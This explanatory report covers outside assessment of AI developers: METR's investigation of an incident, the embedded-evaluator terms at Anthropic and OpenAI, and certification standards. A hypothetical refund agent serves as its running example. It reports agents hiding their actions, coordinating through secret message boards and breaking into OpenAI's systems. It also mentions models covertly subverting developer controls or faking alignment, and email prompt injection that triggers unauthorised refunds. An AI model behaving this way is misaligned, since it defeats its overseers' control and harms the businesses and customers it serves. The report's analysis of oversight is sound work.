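
The Hugging Face investigation shows how an assessor's access can grow, and where it can stop. On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of what outside investigators would need after a serious incident. As The Decoder summarised it, they should be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the incident happened
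- interview staff
- search the training data, for instance to see how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For an even deeper investigation, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI on a much narrower investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research would answer seven questions, six of which resembled questions on METR's list. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded the agents' earlier use of secret message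 boards during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were also not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs.

The team had planned two days on site. It began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how the agents attacked, but they were a poor guide to how all the agents on the message board behaved. OpenAI invited the team back for two more visits, in early and mid-August, for a total of six days on site. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR said that both return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly, so the same team would have published a worse report after the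 first two days.

To test whether the data was complete, the investigators also picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because the transcripts had gaps, they had records of only a bit over 90% of it. Any assessor can use this method when two sets of records should agree. At the retailer, an assessor could pick 100 refunds at random from the bank statement and look for each one in the agent's logs. Even if the assessor found all 100, up to about 3% of refunds could still be missing from the logs, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to failed attacks.

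The assessors also needed access to computing power. Three people had at most 18 working days between them over six days on site, so reading every transcript would have meant more than 70 per person per day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they could not always catch. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for this work. Over the three visits, it also raised the speed limit on that use tenfold and switched off safety filters that had interfered with the analysis.

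The investigators lacked two of the four items on METR's list. They could not search the training data, because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. They also could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the agents had done, not test what they would do in slightly different circumstances.

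The team listed other limits. Some agents had communicated through channels outside the data, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The team relied on OpenAI's statements for some facts, for example that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board. The result is a detailed account of what the agents did during one week, but it cannot show whether OpenAI has since made a repeat unlikely.

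### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reasons to limit an assessor's access. An assessor who can study a safety filter learns how to get round it, and a model without safeguards could help a dishonest assessor carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues point out that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Attackers may also target the assessor instead of the developer. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key in 2026 that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

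Access can also expose trade secrets, because the same few assessors work for competing developers and cannot forget how one company trains its models when they assess another. Transcripts may also contain customers' letters, medical details or passwords, which the customers never agreed to let an assessor read. Customer data is therefore one of the few categories that Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

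Charnock and colleagues draw on methods that other industries have long used for similar problems. A company can have the assessor read sensitive documents in a special room, with an escort and without a wireless connection. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the information needed for the job, and record which files they open. OpenAI used some of these methods when METR and Redwood examined its monitoring system. CNA reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises.

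These measures make the assessor's work harder. If the company records every file the assessor opens, it can see where the investigation is heading before the assessor has reached a conclusion. Employees may also be less frank when an escort is in the room. A company could reduce both problems by giving these records only to security staff who have no part in the assessment, and by allowing private interviews.

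Splitting the assessment team can protect a developer's most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For example, two of an assessor's eight employees might read the developer's training records and tell the other six only whether they support the developer's claim. The six would then have to trust their colleagues' judgement. The two could also agree not to assess a competitor for some time, although this would be hard to arrange in a field with so few experts.

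Technical methods might one day make some of this unnecessary. An assessor can already run certain tests on a model's internals through a controlled connection, without being able to copy the model. More ambitious methods would let a company prove a statement about its training data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think these methods need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, but the assessor would need a reason to trust the summary.

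Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards can probably deal with most of the risks. They rely mainly on practice in other industries, where a stolen document is seldom as valuable as a leading AI model. The argument is strongest for logs, code and interviews, because an assessor can do that work in a locked room, and weaker for white-box access to the newest models. Access also takes staff time, since somebody has to escort the visitors, prepare the data and answer questions. A single contact person can save some of that time, but the assessor should be free to approach other employees directly.

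### When a question could not be assessed

Even under good arrangements, a company will sometimes refuse a request, and the assessor must then be free to report what it could not assess. Suppose the retailer's assessor plans ten checks, the retailer blocks the two that involve payment logs, and the agent passes the other eight. If the report can contain only passes and failures, it will omit the two blocked checks, and the retailer can advertise that its agent passed every check.

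A company's refusal to give an assessor access is often informative. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies have a serious gap in their logs. Half of those 20 refuse to show the logs, and a tenth of the other 80 refuse for legitimate reasons. Of the 18 companies that refuse, 10 have a gap, so a refusal raises the chance of a gap from 20% to about 56%. A reader who isn't told about the refusal will still assume 20%, or less if the rest of the report is favourable. But recording a refusal as a failure would be just as wrong as leaving it out, because 8 of the 18 companies that refused have no gap.

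thezvi notes that Apollo Research will list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI, and that SecureBio already works this way. Tom's Guide argues that outside experts must be able to explain what they could not check. Such an explanation is most useful when the assessor also states what it asked for, what it received and what reason the company gave for withholding the rest.

An assessor that wants to please a client could misuse this freedom. It might avoid an awkward answer by never pressing for the logs, then report that it could not assess them. Fixing the list of questions before the work starts, and publishing it, would make this easier to notice.

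### Testing without permission

Some assessors have no agreement with the company they are testing. If a researcher emails hidden instructions to the retailer's agent to see whether it will pay out, the retailer can't tell the researcher from a thief. The researcher may be breaking the terms of use and, in some countries, perhaps computer misuse law. The retailer could close the researcher's account or sue, and the threat alone may stop the researcher from disclosing a finding.

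A safe harbour is a promise or a legal rule that protects people from such consequences if they meet set conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both developers and lawmakers provide safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. A developer can promise not to ban or sue researchers who test its model, but only a law can also protect them from action by the retailer that runs the agent or by a public prosecutor.

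Brundage and colleagues want the protection to apply only to people who follow established good practice, and not to leave a "liability gap", meaning harm that nobody is responsible for. If a researcher's test makes the agent send £5,000 to strangers, somebody has to bear the loss. A law could protect the researcher from punishment for attempting the attack if the researcher used a test account, stopped at the first success and told the retailer promptly. A researcher who carelessly emptied the account would still have to pay.

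Even a generous safe harbour covers only what researchers can reach from outside. It would let them prove that a poisoned email still triggers a refund, but it would not require the retailer to show them how often this had already happened.

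## What terms have Anthropic and OpenAI given the evaluators working inside them?

An assessor usually has to work inside a company to find out how often its agents have already misbehaved. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced six agreements to let outsiders do so. The terms vary a good deal, and by early December only METR, at Anthropic, had anything close to an employee's access.

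### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. His essay containing the promise, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

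Six days later Anthropic announced its first agreement, with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would red-team the models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic said many of the details were still undecided.

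On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is to allow time to fix findings before publication.

The companies and the assessors then had to agree on contracts. Both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October.

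On 16 November, OpenAI announced four agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

UA.News notes that Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord on independent evaluation. But none of the three appears to have announced an agreement to embed evaluators by early December.

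| Company | Assessor | Task | People and time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Red-teaming, tests of safeguards, alignment assessments | – | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | 6 people | METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | 6 people, 4 months | – |
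| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | METR |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | 6 weeks from early December | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing, devices and workspace |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | – | – |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.)

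Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of these assessors themselves. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for turning someone away, though a company could interpret them broadly to keep out a critic.

The new assessments are much larger than the Hugging Face investigation, which had at most 18 working days on site. Six people working for four months have roughly 500 working days in total. But the four assessments at OpenAI concern models in training and in internal use, so the retailer would learn little from even thorough reports about whether a customer's email can hijack its refund agent. Accenture's red-teaming is more relevant to that question.

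### What METR, Apollo and Transluce may see and publish

Three of the agreements have fairly detailed public terms. Transluce's terms come from its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms come from its own announcement, as quoted by thezvi, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
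|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with their reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it cannot technically provide, or that would endanger security or intellectual property | Any further access Transluce requests |
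| Who selects the staff interviewed | No pre-approved list reported; employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models |
| What the company may have redacted | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
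| Whether the assessor may disclose redactions | Yes, and say whether they were justified | Yes, and explain their effect on the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce's agreement allows redaction on very broad grounds. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove most of the evidence gained through embedding. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a bad finding from it, but they may be able to keep the supporting evidence from the public.

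The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce found during its pilot that such a model was behaving deceptively in OpenAI's tests, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public.

Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. They also plan a longer assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

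These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research for their summer review of its monitoring system. CNA reported that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers of the summary could not know what was missing. The nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and the November agreements provide more on this point.

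METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's AI development gives some idea of how Anthropic's terms work in practice. Anthropic did not stop METR from disputing Anthropic's public risk report, but it redacted a lot. If the October terms governed this report, the agreed categories for redaction must include more than customer data, legal advice and model architecture, because the pace of research is none of these. Anthropic has said that information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive. A category worded that way could cover much of what the public would want to know about how fast the company is developing AI.

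### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside assessors, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an assessor investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public. At the highest level, it has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

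SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the chapter's predecessor. SecureBio's own rules don't let developers remove unfavourable findings from its reports, but a developer that can block publication of a whole report can still keep those findings from being published.

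Suppose ten assessors in the lowest tier each finish a review, and six of the reviews are favourable. If Anthropic approved all six but only two of the four unfavourable ones, 75% of the published reviews would be favourable, compared with 60% of all reviews. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused approval in this way, and it did not use the veto it held over METR's earlier review. But a reader who sees no review from a lowest-tier assessor can't tell whether the assessor is still working or Anthropic has refused approval.

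Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. The expansion would be an improvement, but the prospect of it gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators of leading models should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. Assessors in the lowest tier are not free to publish. Accenture's terms are less clear, because Anthropic said in September that embedded evaluators had access comparable to an employee's, but in October it said that all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access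 and publication rights.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo may publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule makes sense because an attested statement is better evidence than an anonymous quotation. A company that formally confirms a statement is answerable for it in a way that an employee talking casually is not.

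In practice, interviews can still give Apollo leads, but seldom findings it can publish. During the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Under the new terms, Apollo could publish such a remark only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the evidence itself, perhaps in the training data. Apollo would have a fair chance of finding it, since it has access to relevant data. But if an engineer told Apollo that managers knew about a flaw in March and launched anyway, no checkpoint or training record would show this, and OpenAI might well decline to confirm it. The rule is therefore most restrictive about what people at the company knew and decided, which is also the hardest thing for an outsider to learn without interviews.

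It can also bias a report in which every sentence is true. Suppose employees tell Apollo five reassuring things and five worrying ones. OpenAI attests to all five reassuring ones and two of the worrying ones, and Apollo confirms a third worrying one with its own tests. The report then contains five reassuring facts, three worrying ones and two notes that OpenAI declined to attest. The notes show readers that something is missing, but presumably can't include what the employees said.

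### Which employees can talk

OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list and have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally.

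Anthropic's employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, unless it falls into an excluded category. The day before the agreement, METR had asked all developers to allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI's restrictions drew more attention because it had dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva (2026) republished. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI maintains that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

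thezvi notes that all three dismissed employees had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The two accounts of the dismissals could both be true, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluation needed. Nobody outside the company can judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared. Employees who might talk to Apollo don't know what was shared either, so the safest course for them is to say little.

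Balesni also wrote that in the week he left, before the November agreements, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, but he said nobody had a good answer. All three former employees consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but readers can check this criticism against the published terms.

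### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. Slack messages would let an assessor see what employees were worried about before anyone prepared an answer. They also contain many secrets unrelated to safety, which is presumably part of why access is restricted.

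The scope is also narrower than some of the assessors wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment does not cover as much as the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR will choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within a single training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it will cover. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although Anthropic had named such checks as one purpose of embedding evaluators.

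OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to settle disputes. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements may well meet those commitments, but Altman had promised more.

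Apollo at first called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential to the arrangement, and Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated it as covering "one part of one model's training".

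If the pilot continues this way, Apollo will have trouble answering at least two of its four questions: whether models have tried to subvert their developer's controls during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo can't answer the first from part of one model's training, and can answer the second only for the training it sees. The article is short and includes no reply from OpenAI to Meinke's complaint, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI broke a promise or the two sides disagree about what they had agreed to.

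### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The main objection to Anthropic's first evaluation agreement is that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic (2025) announced the group nine months before the agreement and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The open letter against such commercial ties came out on the same day as the evaluation agreement.

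Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will be useful in evaluating its models. It pays Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws attention to the tension between this funding and the evaluator's independence. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic said the partnership is not exclusive. Anthropic expects leading developers to use several evaluators at once, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

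A second evaluator would make a lenient one easier to spot, especially if both examined the same question. But none of these replies addresses the joint business group, which would still earn money from Claude's success even if pooled funds paid for the evaluation.

### Different terms for each assessor

Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI says access depends on what each evaluation needs. This defence is partly fair, because an assessor studying how a behaviour arose in training needs checkpoints, while one reviewing the quality of tests may not.

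Assessors may need different evidence, but that doesn't explain why one should have weaker rights to publish than another. A company that negotiates with each assessor separately can also offer its most demanding critic the narrowest assignment. Common rules on redaction, staff interviews and publication would avoid most of this problem, while access could still be tailored to the question being assessed. Anthropic's tiers are a step in that direction because an assessor at least knows which rights it lacks and could ask for, although Anthropic decides who moves up.

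Goodfire's assignment is the furthest from an independent assessment because it is meant to help OpenAI make its models safer, not to judge them for the public. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to improve safety during training, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

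METR works under both companies' terms, so its work can help show how much the terms matter. At Anthropic it can examine risks, incidents and practices across the company, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. If METR publishes a longer list of problems at Anthropic, the most likely explanation is that it could look in more places there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work at Anthropic. Readers will need the same information from OpenAI before they compare the two.

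Even METR's team at Anthropic has only six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects that they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and that something would go unreviewed. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six are more than a tenth of the organisation, and it could not send teams of that size to many more developers without hiring.

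### What resident inspectors can do that embedded evaluators cannot

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The bank examiners' legal powers are a bigger difference between the two arrangements.

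In the United States, federal bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can subpoena records. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If the examiners find an unsafe practice, the regulator can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank and in serious cases remove its executives.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate, unfettered access that regular employees have. The owner must also make sure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. Inspectors can talk to workers privately, and the law forbids employers to punish workers for giving the Commission safety information. The Commission can order a reactor to shut down.

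METR's laptops, desks and system access at Anthropic look much like the nuclear inspectors' arrangements, but an embedded evaluator has less power when the company refuses something. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a record, put a manager under oath, order the company to stop using a dangerous model, or protect an employee who talks. It also has no legal right to be there, so its access lasts only as long as its contract. When Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can only complain to the board's committee and then tell the public.

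Embedded evaluators have more freedom than bank examiners to report problems publicly. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, and a bank may not publish its own supervisory rating. An examiner who found that a bank's public account of its risks was too rosy would tell the regulator, whereas METR could publicly report the same problem at an AI company. The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, except those on plant security, so an inspector can have legal powers and still report to the public.

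## How are external assessment bodies organised?

Most people who assess AI work for nonprofits, consultancies, certification firms or start-ups, whereas bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for public agencies with powers set by law. For the retailer, the type of organisation largely determines who can overrule the tester and whether the result is a public report, a certificate or private advice.

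### Types of assessment body

| Type | Examples | Main income | Powers | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit research assessor | METR, Transluce | Donations | Only what its agreement with the developer allows | Public report on a model or company |
| Commercial assessor or consultancy | Accenture's Faculty, Gray Swan | Fees from clients | Only what its contract allows | Test results and advice, mainly for the client |
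| Certification firm | Schellman, BSI | Fees from the organisations it certifies | Can grant, suspend or withdraw a certificate | Certificate or audit report |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Public money | Depends on its government, though most tests so far have relied on developers' cooperation | Test results and guidance |
| Standard-setter | AVERI, AI Evaluator Forum | – | None, unless others adopt its rules | Standards and proposals |

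The types overlap. SecureBio, for example, is a nonprofit but asks some companies to cover its costs.

A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, but its board can still include people with other business interests. For example, Transformer lists Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, as a member of METR's board. He also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents, and joined Brundage and many others in writing a proposal for outside audits. Because the field is so small, the same people may assess AI, sell certificates and advise governments on both.

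Consultancies and certification firms both work for fees, but their staff tend to have different skills. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. A red team that hijacks the retailer's agent might not ask who can raise the refund cap, and an auditor might check every change to the cap without attacking the agent.

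A government institute doesn't need clients' fees, but it may lack the means to run a test itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of ten institutes in three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In all three tests, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the 2025 test of AI agents. Kenyan staff wrote tasks and tools for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are close to the retailer's worries, but there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

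Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can reach and publish its own judgements, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. An institute that helped write a joint test might meet none of these conditions. The records don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, proposes how audits should be done but does not carry them out. The AI Evaluator Forum, the other standard-setter in the table, doesn't assess anyone either, but its members do. They therefore know from experience which rules are practical, though they also have a reason to avoid rules they could not meet themselves.

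### How a well-built assessor works inside

Certification firms have the most detailed rules on internal structure. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, and IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces many of its clauses. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It builds on an older standard for certifying management systems, and the Indian accreditation board NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) sets out clauses from both. These standards don't bind METR or a hired red team, but either could adopt most of their rules.

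The first protection concerns ownership and the board. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier and any company it controls must not design, make, install or maintain what it certifies. The certifier must also identify and reduce any bias that its governance could create, but the standard's clauses on impartiality do not expressly ban clients from the board. A cautious certifier would still keep clients off its board, since a board member from the retailer could influence the budget of the team testing the retailer's agent.

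Certifiers also must not consult for the clients they certify. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a body that certifies a company's AI management may not advise that company on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions. An auditor could tell the retailer that nothing stops its agent from splitting a refund in two, but not which product to buy to prevent it.

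People and firms that have advised a client usually have to wait before they can assess it. The management-system rules that NABCB reproduces recognise two years as a minimum gap between consulting for a client and auditing it. ISO/IEC 17065 lets each certifier choose the period for its own reviewers and decision-makers, and notes that two years is common.

Sales staff can also threaten impartiality, though less obviously. Both standards list marketing and commissions for referring new clients among the possible threats. A well-designed body would go further and keep anyone whose pay depends on renewals from influencing whether the client passes. Prices can create pressure too. A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a certifier that charges extra for a faster decision. If the retailer has paid to get its certificate before Christmas, the sales team will resent a reviewer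 who wants another week of tests.

The reviewer should also be someone other than the tester. ISO/IEC 17065 bars anyone who took part in the evaluation from reviewing the results or deciding on the certificate, though one person may do both the review and the decision. Under ISO/IEC 42006, reviewers and the staff who handle appeals also need to understand AI and auditing. Without that knowledge, a reviewer could confirm that the tester's report was complete but not notice that the attacks were too weak.

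A certifier also needs outsiders who can question its management. ISO/IEC 17065 calls for a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality", which is often a committee. Members can include clients, their customers, regulators and consumer groups. No single interest may predominate, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. A2LA explains that a certifier can weight votes to prevent one interest from dominating. For example, if two of its employees sit with one outside representative, each employee can have half a vote.

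The committee must have access to all the information it needs. If management ignores its advice, the committee can go to the authorities or the accreditation body, but it must still respect clients' confidentiality. For example, BSI, a large British certifier, has appointed independent impartiality committees around the world, according to its *Certification Business Policy*.

The retailer can appeal if the certifier refuses a certificate, and a shopper whose address the agent leaked can complain that the certifier should not have granted one. Someone who had no part in the original work should make or approve the decision on an appeal or complaint. A certifier must explain these procedures to anyone who asks, disclose its sources of income and provide general information on its fees. Its clients must keep a record of complaints about the certified product and show it to the certifier on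 request.

These rules protect the public less than they might seem to, because ISO/IEC 17065 makes nearly everything a certifier learns about a client confidential unless the client agrees to publication. By contrast, METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish its findings, except for agreed categories of information. A certifier could know far more than METR about a company's weaknesses and tell the public only that the company has a certificate.

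### The retailer's agent goes through AIUC-1

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for certifying AI agents, in 2025. It raised $15 million the same year from investors who included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas. They cover security and data protection, as well as broader matters such as accountability and harm to society.

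The retailer first has to decide what it wants to certify. Sensiba audits against the AIUC-1 standard, and its *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes a first stage in which the auditor and client identify the agent, review its design and agree on the evidence needed. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the client free to choose which tools and data flows to include. The retailer could certify the part of its agent that reads email and looks up orders, and leave out the part that pays refunds.

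AIUC itself has argued against such narrow assessments. In July 2026, it responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends assessing the complete system in use, including tools, permissions and spending limits. It adds that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment has adequate controls.

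If the refund tool is in scope, an outside auditor next checks the controls around it. The retailer would have to show its code, configuration and logs. As it happens, AIUC's response uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example. The auditor would look for:

- settings that restrict which tools the agent can use
- limits on the rate or value of transactions
- records of every tool call
- human approval for sensitive actions, if the retailer has chosen this additional control.

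A £100 limit on each transaction would not be enough for this retailer, because the agent could still pay £180 in two parts. An auditor who only confirmed that the limit existed would miss this, but a technical test might reveal it.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. It tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, puts the test library at more than 5,000 scenarios covering many kinds of failure (*AIUC-1 Explained*, 2026). If 500 of them tried to trigger a refund and all failed, then by the 3/*n* rule up to about 0.6% of similar attacks could still succeed. The result would be weak evidence about attacks unlike those in the library. Mindgard notes that human red-teamers typically add multi-step attacks, which matter for an agent that answers customers' emails.

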